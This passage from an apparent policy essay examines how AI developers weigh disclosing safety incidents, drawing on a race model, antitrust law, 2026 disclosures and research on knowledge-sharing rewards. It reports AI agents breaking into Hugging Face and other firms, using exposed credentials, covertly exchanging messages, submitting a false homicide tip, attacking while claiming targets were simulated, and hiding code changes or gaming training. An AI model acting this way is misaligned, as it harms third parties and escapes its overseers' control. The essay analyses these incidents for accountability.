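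The teams also have a level of *enmity*, which ranges from 0, where a team does not care who builds a successful AI, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues compared teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. When teams know nobody's capability, a slightly less cautious team becomes slightly more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. These effects balance when safety equals the maximum capability divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, capped at 1. The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams in two situations.

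| What the teams know | Chance of disaster with enmity 1 and maximum capability 1.5 | Chance of disaster with enmity 0.5 and maximum capability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 50% |
| Only their own | 50% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 52% | 67% |

Knowing teams' capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to catch up, and a leader that sees a close rival cuts its own to stay ahead. The right-hand column shows an exception, where enmity is low and capability matters little compared with taking risks. In that case, the race is safer when every team knows all the teams' capabilities than when each knows only its own.

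"Information" in this model means how capable the teams are, not their safety findings, so the model is not a reason to keep those findings secret. But an incident report can reveal both. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in warned other developers to check their tests and also showed them how well OpenAI's agents could hack. A developer worried about speeding up the race could tell its rivals what to search for and leave out how skilfully its model behaved.

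The model also suggests that s depends on enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team gains nothing when a rival's AI is safe, so it would get no return from helping to make that AI safer. The return rises as enmity falls. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity. If they are right, sharing now could make later sharing more attractive.

The model assumes a single winner, which describes the industry poorly so far, since developers have repeatedly overtaken one another and none has won outright. It also treats every precaution as a handicap, so it cannot represent one strong reason for sharing. A shared finding that made precautions less burdensome would let a team be safer without falling behind.

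### Willing developers and competition law

Two developers can escape the dilemma by agreeing that each will share if the other does. In the example, each gets 3 if both keep the agreement. But agreements between competitors can break competition (antitrust) law, and developers that have decided sharing is in their interest may still not share for fear of breaking it.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law from 1890, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements outright, including those that fix prices. They judge many others by the *rule of reason*, weighing how much an agreement harms competition against how much it benefits competition.

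A developer that just publishes a finding has made no agreement, so it runs little risk under section 1. However, a developer that shares alone ends up with −3 in the example. The legal risk is therefore greatest for the exchanges most likely to benefit the developers. If lawyers at the two companies put the expected cost of an antitrust case above 3 each, the exchange will not happen. An exemption would remove this obstacle, but a developer that shared alone would still end up with −3, and one that prefers silence would have no new reason to share.

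Some evidence suggests that such fears are real. The website Just Security reports that the law is so unclear that companies' lawyers won't let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security problems. Employees of leading developers often say privately that this is a central reason they don't collaborate more. Collaboration may be even harder for small companies, which have less money for legal reviews. Felstead (2025) likewise argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter developers from sharing information and testing models together, even when the benefits are clear.

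Developers can also use legal advice as a cover for commercial motives, as in rationalised hiding, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the difference. Lawyers have not blocked all sharing, since the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement went ahead.

Developers have had little official antitrust guidance. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, partly because they did not cover new technologies such as AI, according to the American Action Forum. In February 2026, the agencies asked for public comments on a replacement. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a think tank that favours free markets, urged them to name kinds of AI safety cooperation that they would not challenge. The agencies were still working on the new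 guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

### Sharing facts and agreeing to slow down

In September 2026 the legal argument shifted from sharing knowledge to slowing development. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that work on their risks could keep up. He wrote that the US government should mediate safety discussions between developers or at least enable them. It could enable them without taking part, but it would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes him.

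Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting. The companies were already talking by then. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported on 15 September that OpenAI was working with its top competitors on safety problems, and a senior OpenAI executive said they had been doing so for several weeks.

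Four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California on 18 September (*Buist v. Anthropic PBC*). They allege that the companies breached section 1 by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, and that this reduced the value of the plaintiffs' subscriptions. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they seek treble damages (three times the loss they can prove) and an order to stop the conduct.

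Their complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked emails or secret minutes. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. It also uses Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking an antitrust risk, and Altman's decision not to wait as evidence of intent. If courts accept this reasoning, a developer that publicly asks whether some form of cooperation is legal may be supplying evidence against itself. That would discourage developers from seeking the legal clarity that their lawyers say they lack.

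The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies' safety worries are fake. As Huamani (2026) explains in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs also accept that each company may slow down on its own and object only to an agreement. This distinction helps show why sharing safety facts is legally much safer than a joint slowdown.

If one developer tells another that its agents escaped from a test through a badly configured connection, both can still release any product at any time and at any price. Customers lose nothing and may get a safer product. If the two developers instead agree to delay their next models by three months, the delay may be wise, but it directly restricts competition because customers have to wait longer for the models.

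A single conversation can include both safety facts and commercially sensitive information. One safety team may warn another about a dangerous behaviour, then ask when the other company plans to release its next model and whether it would wait for a fix. The release date is commercially sensitive, and a joint promise to wait is the kind of agreement that the lawsuit challenges. Developers can lower the risk by discussing only what happened, how to detect it and how to fix it, and by deciding separately what to do next.

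### An exemption, guidance or neither

Most of the public argument about antitrust exemptions concerns slowing down, so it applies less to information sharing than it may seem to. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports the views of a panel of antitrust experts on how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption, but the most common view was that agency guidance would help.

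Several experts recommended using existing tools. A company can describe a plan to the Department of Justice and ask for a *business review letter*, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC can issue advisory opinions. One expert wanted the agencies to answer such requests promptly, and warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

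Another expert doubted that courts could accept improved safety as an excuse for an agreement that harms competition. The expert cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected that defence from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The precedent is a serious problem for a joint slowdown, whose purpose is to restrain competition for the sake of safety, but it matters much less for an exchange of safety facts, which need not restrain competition.

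Government officials have shown little sympathy for the companies. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while also seeking antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out new competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The request described in that report is for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. Outside government, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the demand for an exemption a ruse.

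The companies may not need an antitrust waiver to share safety findings. Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths to AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves developers more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. This supports Altman's position on starting without a waiver, at least for exchanges of facts. Some legal risk remains, and a cautious lawyer may still prefer a written promise from the government.

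Congress has made such a promise for computer security. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange signs of cyber threats or ways to defend against them, or help one another prevent or investigate threats, for cybersecurity purposes. The Act does not protect price-fixing, the division of markets, or exchanges of prices, customer lists and future competitive plans.

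Some AI incidents would probably qualify. When an agent breaks into a company through an unknown software flaw, a description of the flaw helps defend computers, whether the attacker is a person or a model. A finding that a certain kind of training makes models hide their intentions fits the Act much less well, because it concerns a model's behaviour rather than an attack on a computer system. An article on the website Lawfare suggests that Congress could base a new law on AI safety cooperation on the cybersecurity exemption.

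The exemption has not always been in force. Congress let the Act expire on 30 September 2025, as scheduled, then revived it in November until the end of January 2026. Lawfare described the exemption as in place in March 2026. Because the renewals have been short, a developer that wants to rely on the exemption has to check that the Act is in force on the day it shares information.

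## What AI developers have disclosed

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published long accounts of their own failures, and Google and Meta confirmed others more briefly. They did so even though, in the two-developer game, each company does better by keeping quiet, whatever the other does. These disclosures are the best available evidence of how reluctant developers are to disclose failures.

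In each case, it matters when the failure happened, when the developer discovered it and when the developer told somebody. A long wait between the failure and its discovery usually means slow detection, which is a problem of ability. Only a wait after discovery can reveal unwillingness to disclose. It also matters who else knew. A company that announces a failure nobody else has noticed accepts consequences it could have avoided, but it has little left to hide if it is only confirming a newspaper's story.

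### OpenAI and the break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. It had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, describes what followed. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged odd activity in the company's research systems. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that the two events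 were probably connected, and told the public on 21 July.

The break-in counts as unnoticed until 20 July under the four-question test. OpenAI enquired as a worried customer, which supports this, because it would have had little reason to ask if it had known it was the attacker.

Once OpenAI knew about the incident, it probably could not have kept it secret for long, because Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server and the outside account that the agents had used. When an incident would come out anyway, sharing it adds no exposure, so in the invented numbers the result for a developer that alone shares a warning with no commercial value rises from 0 to +2. OpenAI's prompt announcement fits that calculation, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do about a failure that no outsider could trace.

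A later update is better evidence of voluntary disclosure. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) added that its models had used exposed credentials on four accounts at four other services during the incident, and on a few more accounts during other tests. Hugging Face had no obvious way to discover the accounts from the other tests. However, the update was not entirely unprompted, as Fortune (2026) reported the next day that security researchers, executives and much of the AI industry were pressing OpenAI to share what it had learned.

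OpenAI could have warned others before the break-in. One team had seen the agents' message board in late May. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert worked out that agents in a hacking test were using an internal system to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI describes this alert in its technical report but omits it from the 16-entry timeline in the shorter summary it published the same day.

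This near miss is hard to classify. The staff understood it well enough to write a one-line warning, and in its accounts OpenAI mentions no legal ban on sending one. But on-call staff rarely have the authority to tell outsiders. The leaders who handled the next alert, on 5 July, did not know about the message board, so "unnoticed" is probably the fairest label for the company as a whole. A public warning on 27 June would have come 26 days before Anthropic began to search its own records.

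OpenAI did share one finding quickly. On 6 July it told JFrog about the flaw that the agents had found and exploited in JFrog's software. Security teams have a long-standing custom of reporting flaws to the software's maker, and doing so reveals little of commercial value. They had no such custom for reporting that an AI agent had found a flaw and used it without permission.

### METR's investigation of OpenAI

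OpenAI also let outsiders examine the incident. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. They stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

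That statement covers what the company removed from the investigators' report, but not what was outside their assignment. According to Redwood Research, the assignment covered 26 June to 13 July, which excludes both the signs that staff saw in May and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The investigators were studying how the agents behaved, so they had little reason to establish which employees knew what. An outsider would need that information to tell whether the company failed to notice a failure or withheld it.

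METR wants much wider access for future investigations. According to The Decoder, investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar events. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the investigations into recent incidents as voluntary and limited, and concludes that they left important questions open.

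OpenAI's own report has a similar gap. It focuses on technical lessons, and the company was still reviewing how its staff respond when models misbehave during training and testing. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still had not disclosed everything.

Some of that reticence may come from fear of lawsuits. OpenAI hired outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, to assist its lawyers. American companies often organise investigations this way because it can help them keep some findings out of court. California did sue OpenAI over the break-in in November.

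### One contractor and four developers

The break-ins involving the testing contractor Irregular offer a better comparison, because the same fault affected Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Irregular said the companies concerned had known since late July, so differences in detection explain less of what each company did next.

Anthropic provides the clearest example of a developer choosing to disclose. It found its first three cases on 24 July, contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and published on 30 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything, so Anthropic could probably have waited longer to disclose the cases.

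Meta's case became public on 5 August, when the technology news site The Information reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had entered an unidentified company's systems and changed things there (The Korea Times, *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing, The Information reports*, 2026). Meta acknowledged the break-in the same day (CBS News, *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*). Meta may already have been preparing an announcement, so the fact that the press reported the incident first does not prove that the company meant to stay silent.

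In its statement, quoted by Reuters, Meta compared its case to "previously reported instances with other companies". OpenAI spoke first, so it could not make that comparison. The exposure cost, e, probably falls as more developers admit to similar failures, because each new admission looks less like one company's incompetence. If so, the first developer to disclose lowers e for the others.

Google saw no need to announce harmless events and confirmed its three cases only in September. Anthropic had the worse case and published first, so severity could explain the difference only if it led companies to disclose sooner. By October Anthropic was publishing events it considered minor, which a company following Google's reasoning would not have disclosed.

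For more than a month, Google was unwilling to tell the public, while Anthropic was willing within a week. Four companies and one faulty test set-up are too few to show what causes the difference, but they suggest that reluctance varies widely among developers facing similar competition.

Anthropic also stood to gain from comparing its incidents with OpenAI's. Its July post praised OpenAI for publishing and listed differences between the two companies' incidents. Anthropic pointed out, for example, that it had found its cases through its own search and that its newest model had stopped unprompted. Both points are relevant to safety, but they also flatter Anthropic, and readers should expect companies to choose what they emphasize in this way when they disclose voluntarily.

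### The incident that Anthropic missed

Anthropic's first account was incomplete. US Representative Greg Casar had written to the company on 10 August, and a follow-up letter from his office listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered. These included which models and periods the search of 141,006 test runs covered, and whether the company could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones.

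In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search, which relied on AI agents to look through the records, had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while collecting material for METR to review.

The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

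The fourth break-in went unnoticed for about seven months, even though Anthropic was actively looking for such cases and had already published three. METR did not find it, but its outside review helped uncover it, because preparing the records for review led Anthropic to look at them again. Developers that invite no outside review lose that benefit, and their silence may reflect ignorance of their own incidents more often than outsiders can tell.

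### The UK institute's test of Claude Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, discovered on 28 July that AI models had taken unsanctioned actions in its July test, so Anthropic never had the chance to conceal the incident. The institute published an incident report on 4 August. That report, as quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*, attributed 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5. Those 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, or about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

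The institute sells no models, so publishing could not put it at a competitive disadvantage. It still risked blame, because it had designed the test, deliberately left internet access on, and had to admit that agents under its supervision had targeted members of the public. It published within a week anyway. One institution's conduct cannot settle the matter, but the two-developer game would lead us to expect this from an organization with no customers to lose.

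Anthropic responded publicly to the August report by stressing that the institute had tested the models under "deliberately permissive conditions", with safeguards removed and no specific restrictions on their internet use, as KRDO reported. This description was accurate, and it placed part of the responsibility on the institute.

On 23 October, 80 days after the first report, the institute and Anthropic published separate investigations of why the model had behaved as it did. Anthropic chose to publish its own, but gave up little secrecy because the institute was publishing on the same subject. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) presents the August report as a first step, taken before the institute had studied the model's part in the incident. In the terms of the test, the failure was unnoticed until 28 July. Its causes remained poorly understood for much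 longer, but the August report still gave a useful warning.

As part of the October work, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation, as described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other providers' models. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real.

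Before those results came out, the institute had already run a new test, which it said was prompted by accounts of its own incident and those at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Another AI model simulated the whole environment so that no real attack could occur. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The institute ran the test before Astra's public release, so OpenAI received a safety benefit that rested partly on its rivals' disclosures. This is the benefit b in the two-developer game, delivered here through a government body.

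### Anthropic's report of 9 October

The events that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October were much milder. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds: running commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, reaching restricted data and evading limits on a browsing tool. Anthropic judged that they had minimal real-world effect, and published them as part of an effort to report on its models' behaviour more often than its regular documents allow.

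On 18 July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Claude submitted a tip saying it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

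Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after the event and two days before the company published its report. These dates alone don't show how long Anthropic had known about the tip. TechCrunch reported that the company took over two months to discover it, as relayed by Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*. If this second-hand account is right, Anthropic learned of the tip after 18 September and told the police within 19 days, so slow detection accounts for at least three-quarters of the delay.

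The remaining days may include some reluctance, or only the time needed to check the facts and find other cases. Anthropic disclosed the false tip by choice, since the police had no reason to look for it. But once it had notified them and other government agencies, it could no longer control who spoke about it, and the police department issued its own statement. A developer that intends to warn everyone affected will therefore often give up secrecy before deciding whether to publish.

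Anthropic did not name the organisations involved and gave less detail about each case, partly because they had asked it not to name them and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. A request is not a legal ban, so Anthropic counts as unwilling to share this information under the four-question test. Yet its stated reasons have nothing to do with rivals or lawsuits. The test needs to allow for developers that are unwilling because disclosure would harm somebody else, since a reward that overcame such unwillingness could do damage.

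### Slow detection and slow disclosure

The dates allow a rough comparison of how long each developer took to discover an event and then to make it public. Several intervals are approximate because a company gave only the month.

| Case | From event to discovery | From discovery to public account | What led to the public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 9 days | 1 day | Hugging Face had announced the attack and held evidence that pointed to OpenAI |
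| Claude's first three break-ins | Three to four months for the earliest | 6 days | Anthropic's own search, after OpenAI's announcement |
| Claude's fourth break-in | About seven months | Less than six weeks | Anthropic's preparations for an outside review |
| Gemini's three break-ins | About two months | More than a month | A newspaper's enquiry |
| Claude's false police tip | More than two months | Three weeks at most | Anthropic's own decision |

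Except perhaps in Google's case, the developer took longer to discover the event than to publish it after discovery. Better monitoring would therefore have brought most of these warnings forward by more than any reward for sharing could have. For the earliest of Claude's first three break-ins, such a reward could have saved at most six days of the more than three months between the break-in and its publication.

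Rewards can still matter, because discovery depends partly on how hard a developer looks. Reading millions of transcripts costs money, and a company that expects only bad publicity from the result has less reason to pay for it. A reward for disclosure could give the company more reason to search. That might shorten the time before a problem is discovered, even though the reward directly affects only the time between discovery and disclosure.

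### Safety findings beside incidents

Developers regularly publish safety findings that do not harm them to disclose, because the findings describe how models behave in an artificial test and nobody has been hurt. After its blackmail experiments, Anthropic published further case studies in which agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person who was acting on their behalf. It has also reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour in the original blackmail tests.

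OpenAI's August reports describe an incident and findings that other companies can use. OpenAI reported that the tendency to attack infrastructure in one test could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it ran the test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. It also disclosed in its summary that complicated forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the break-in. A company has an obvious motive to publish a reassuring result like the first, so the second is better evidence of candour. It suggests that OpenAI's own training may have made the problem worse.

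Internal rules can hold back a finding before anyone outside the company knows it exists. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research, including a six-month delay for generative AI papers it considered strategic. Such a rule is meant to limit the competitive cost, c, and is most likely to delay papers on training methods that also improve capability.

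A delay lowers c, because the developer can use its method for six months before rivals read about it. It also lowers b, the benefit to those rivals, which may have trained new models without the method by then. For a finding about a serious danger, the lost months could matter more than the commercial advantage that the delay protects. By the four-question test, a developer with such a rule is unwilling to share until the delay ends, even if its researchers would gladly publish sooner.

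Rival developers still contribute to joint research. About a year after the Financial Times's report, Google and three other developers supplied internal models and unpublished information for METR's May 2026 study of misbehaving agents.

A developer can have a strict publication rule and still contribute to such a study. Describing how agents misbehave need not reveal any company's training recipe, so c can be close to zero. A study that covers several developers probably also embarrasses each of them less than a solo admission would, which lowers e. If c and e were both zero, a lone sharer in the invented example would gain 2. If c were 8 instead, as for a training method that also improves capability, the sharer would lose 6. Rivals can therefore cooperate sincerely on studies of misbehaviour while keeping their most useful methods to themselves.

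### Failures that nobody has disclosed

Somebody eventually made all these cases public, so they cannot show what share of known incidents developers disclose. Nobody outside the companies can count the incidents that stay private. If one developer published every failure it found and another published only the failures that outsiders were about to discover, each might announce three incidents in a year, and a reader could not tell the companies apart.

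Press reports do not show what share of incidents developers disclose. Journalists reported both the Meta and the Google case before the company had announced anything. This does not show that developers usually stay silent, because journalists can break only the stories that companies have not already told, and the same pattern would appear even if developers disclosed nearly everything.

Anthropic redacted an incident from one of its risk reports, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Claude read the redacted text and judged that the incident was important and that Anthropic could publish it in some form. If Claude was right, no law or contract prevented Anthropic from disclosing at least part of the incident, and the company was unwilling to do so. But a model's opinion of its own developer's redactions is weak evidence,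 and Anthropic may have been protecting a third party, as it was when it left out names in October.

The dates of discovery also come mostly from the developers. Only Google can say exactly when its staff first understood what Gemini had done, and OpenAI's 27 June alert shows that "discovery" may have no single date. A company that wants to look prompt can count from the day its leaders understood the problem, even if other employees saw signs of it weeks earlier. Investigators could check such claims if they were allowed to interview employees and read internal messages from the whole period.

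Other gaps in the evidence may make developers look more secretive than they are. They can exchange warnings privately, through the Frontier Model Forum or between individual safety teams, and outsiders would seldom hear of it. In September OpenAI said it had been working with its top competitors on safety problems for several weeks. The rivals who most need to know about safety failures may already know about some that the public has never heard of.

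## Explicit rewards and soft rewards

Developers that exchange warnings in private each get something in return, which researchers who study knowledge sharing count as a reward, along with money, promotion and praise. In *Social exchange for knowledge exchange*, the information scientist Hazel Hall (2001) reviewed what organisations had offered people for their knowledge and divided the rewards into two groups. *Explicit rewards*, which Hall also calls hard rewards, are tangible, such as a bonus, while *soft rewards* are intangible, such as a better reputation.

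Hall drew on exchange theory, according to which people compare the deals open to them and choose those that bring the most value for the least sacrifice. A company can take part in an exchange just as a person can, so Hall's classification is easier to apply to rival developers than Hinds and Pfeffer's account of employees' motives. However, most of Hall's examples concern employees.

Exchanges take several forms. In a *direct exchange*, two parties depend on each other, as when two safety teams swap warnings. In a *generalised exchange*, people give to a group and expect a return from someone in it, though not necessarily the person they helped. Developers do roughly this when they publish their incidents and learn from what others publish. In a *productive exchange*, nobody benefits unless everyone takes part. METR's study of misbehaving agents came close to this, because it could compare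 developers only if several contributed.

### Five kinds of reward

Hall lists three explicit rewards. *Economic reward* means higher pay, shares or a bonus. IBM, for example, split a bonus between the employee who supplied knowledge and the one who used it. *Access to information* means contributors can use what others contribute. *Career advancement or security* means promotion or a promise of future work. McKinsey and Andersen Consulting chose partners partly by the votes of colleagues, who valued cooperation above the ability to compete.

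Companies can earn explicit rewards too. Toyota's component suppliers shared production knowledge in a network Toyota organised. They cut their costs, learned from the other members and expected Toyota to give them more work.

The two soft rewards are *enhanced reputation* and *personal satisfaction*. The oil-services company Schlumberger highlighted the names of people who contributed to its internal news pages. A team at McKinsey took pride in answering colleagues' requests within 24 hours.

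One of Hall's examples of personal satisfaction involves rivals. Staff from competing Silicon Valley companies used to meet at a bar called the Wagon Wheel and help one another with technical problems. According to the study Hall cites, they cared more about solving the problem than about their employers. The satisfaction of solving problems therefore encouraged them to share information, which their employers might well have forbidden.

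### Conditions that help people share

Some of the researchers Hall reviewed warned that rewards can turn a moral obligation to share into self-interest. Hall therefore also lists conditions that make sharing more likely without paying for it:

- Sharing is an explicit duty, with time set aside for it.
- People may experiment, and the organisation accepts that some experiments will fail.
- The organisation values a contribution whatever the contributor's rank.
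- People belong to a community whose members trust one another.
- The tools for sharing are easy to use and obviously useful.

*Creation and recreation* (Hall and Graham, 2004) restates the rewards and conditions and adds a condition that different groups share points of reference, such as a classification scheme. AI developers lack an important point of reference, an agreed definition of an incident.

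An explicit duty can work where an invitation has failed. At Citibank, one database began to grow only after the company made employees responsible for adding to it. But people can also fulfil a duty by submitting useless material. In *Sharing capability*, Hall (2002) interviewed staff who managed knowledge sharing at a large multinational firm. One told a story about somebody at another organisation who submitted the telephone directory because they were tired of being asked for material.

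The firm officially judged employees partly on how well they shared knowledge. Yet its timesheets had no code for time spent sharing. Most of the ten people whose interviews Hall had analysed by then thought sharing made little difference to pay or promotion. "It's written on the walls, but it's not lived," one of them said of the firm's declared values. An AI developer could likewise promise to share its safety findings but give its engineers no time to write them up.

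Permission to fail matters because people who fear blame tend to keep quiet until they have proof. One of Hall's interviewees found it harder to extract knowledge about failed projects than about successful ones, although there was more to learn from the failures. An engineer at an AI developer who sees something odd in a test log, but cannot show that it is dangerous, may wait to report it for the same reason. Permission to fail would help that engineer speak to colleagues, but it would do nothing about the lawsuits and rivals the company has to consider when deciding whether to tell outsiders.

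Hall later became more doubtful about rewards. For *The knowledge trap* (2004), a doctoral thesis on the accounting and consulting firm KPMG in the UK, Hall used twenty interviews and more than a hundred company documents. Hall concluded that the low status of the staff in charge of knowledge sharing had done much to hold it back, and questioned whether researchers should focus on managers' incentives rather than on the setting in which people work. In *Borrowed theory*, Hall also cites a survey of 467 employees by Bock and Kim, who found that people's attitude to sharing mattered more than any reward they expected.

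These findings are a reason for caution about treating Hall's list of rewards as a set of instructions. But KPMG's employees all worked for one firm, so a better setting might have been enough for them. AI developers would still lose something by informing a competitor, even in a better setting.

### Code breakers competing for one prize

Hall and Graham studied people who shared knowledge with their direct rivals. In September 1999 the journalist Simon Singh published *The Code Book*, a history of cryptography, and offered £10,000 to the first reader to break ten coded messages printed at the end. Two months later a competitor set up an online discussion group for people working on the codes. It grew to more than 2,500 members, including schoolchildren, amateurs and professionals, who gave one another hints and encouragement even though they were competing for the same prize.

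Hall and Graham first read the group's messages to see how often people asked for help and how often they offered it. They then sent a questionnaire to a systematic random sample of 100 members, asking why they had joined, what they had gained and how much they took part. Thirty replied, mostly men under 40 who described themselves as beginners. Hall and Graham also interviewed eight members at length and spoke to Singh.

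People had joined the group mainly to benefit from what others knew. Their most common reasons were to learn about code breaking, to get help with a particular problem and to see how far everyone else had got. The least common was to meet people. Everyone who replied had learned something from the group, and 77% thought membership gave them an advantage over competitors outside it.

Helping others became a reason for members to come back, though it was not why they joined. Members who asked for help offered to repay it later. Some members praised the most generous contributors, and some complained about people who read the messages and gave nothing. Many shared knowledge expecting that somebody in the group would eventually help them, which is called generalised exchange. Hall and Graham think admiration also motivated contributors, because members highly valued cleverness.

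The group was open to anyone, so access to its knowledge rewarded people for joining whether or not they contributed. Hall and Graham conclude that access attracts people to a group but does not ensure that they contribute. To gain reputation and satisfaction from helping, people had to post something useful.

### What the competitors kept to themselves

Members readily shared facts that were fairly easy to find, but Singh told the researchers that very few offered "the sort of knowledge that might jeopardise their chances of winning". Hall and Graham describe the members as cooperating without truly collaborating. More valuable exchanges seem to have happened in small private groups, including one formed to attack the ninth code.

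The prize went to five Swedes who had worked as a team from the start. Hall and Graham searched the group's messages for the winners' surnames and found only 13 contributions before their win was announced. The true number was slightly higher. In their own account, *How we Cracked the Code Book Ciphers*, Almgren, Andersson and colleagues (2000) admit that two of them invented another member and posted a joke about juggling notation under that name.

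The Swedes hid their progress because they had decided to try to win. They reasoned that even knowing how many people had broken a code would help rivals judge how hard it was.

The Swedes did not keep all their progress secret. In November 1999 Jim Gillogly, an American code breaker and leading competitor, announced that he had broken the ninth code. The Swedes privately told him that they had broken it too, and he kept their secret. They gave up little by telling him, because he already had the solution. Gillogly later offered to forward some potentially valuable programs that a Dutch mathematician had supplied for the tenth code. The Swedes asked for them, partly because saying they did not need the programs would have revealed how far they had got.

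The competition also offered some reward for openness. Singh's *Leader Board* publicly listed the first people to break each code, which competitors could use to gauge their rivals. Nobody had broken all ten codes by 1 October 2000, so the leaders on that list, Gillogly and a partner, received £1,000. The Swedes had broken nine by mid-May but had kept quiet about it. Even if coming forward had guaranteed them the £1,000, keeping quiet would have been the better bet as long as it raised their chance of winning the £10,000 by more than ten percentage points.

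The winning team broke the last code on 5 October. Six days later they finished a detailed account of how they had solved all ten, with a warning that it would spoil the puzzle for anyone still trying. They had already won, so sharing their methods with rivals could no longer hurt their chances. Similarly, an AI developer may become more willing to describe an old training method once it has moved on to a better one.

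### How far the code breakers resemble AI developers

Hall and Graham advise caution because members had unusually good reasons not to share too much, including a wish not to spoil the puzzle for people who wanted to solve it alone. Nobody could earn money directly by sharing, whereas an employer can offer pay and build a stronger community. The researchers also could not interview many of the volunteers who lived outside the UK.

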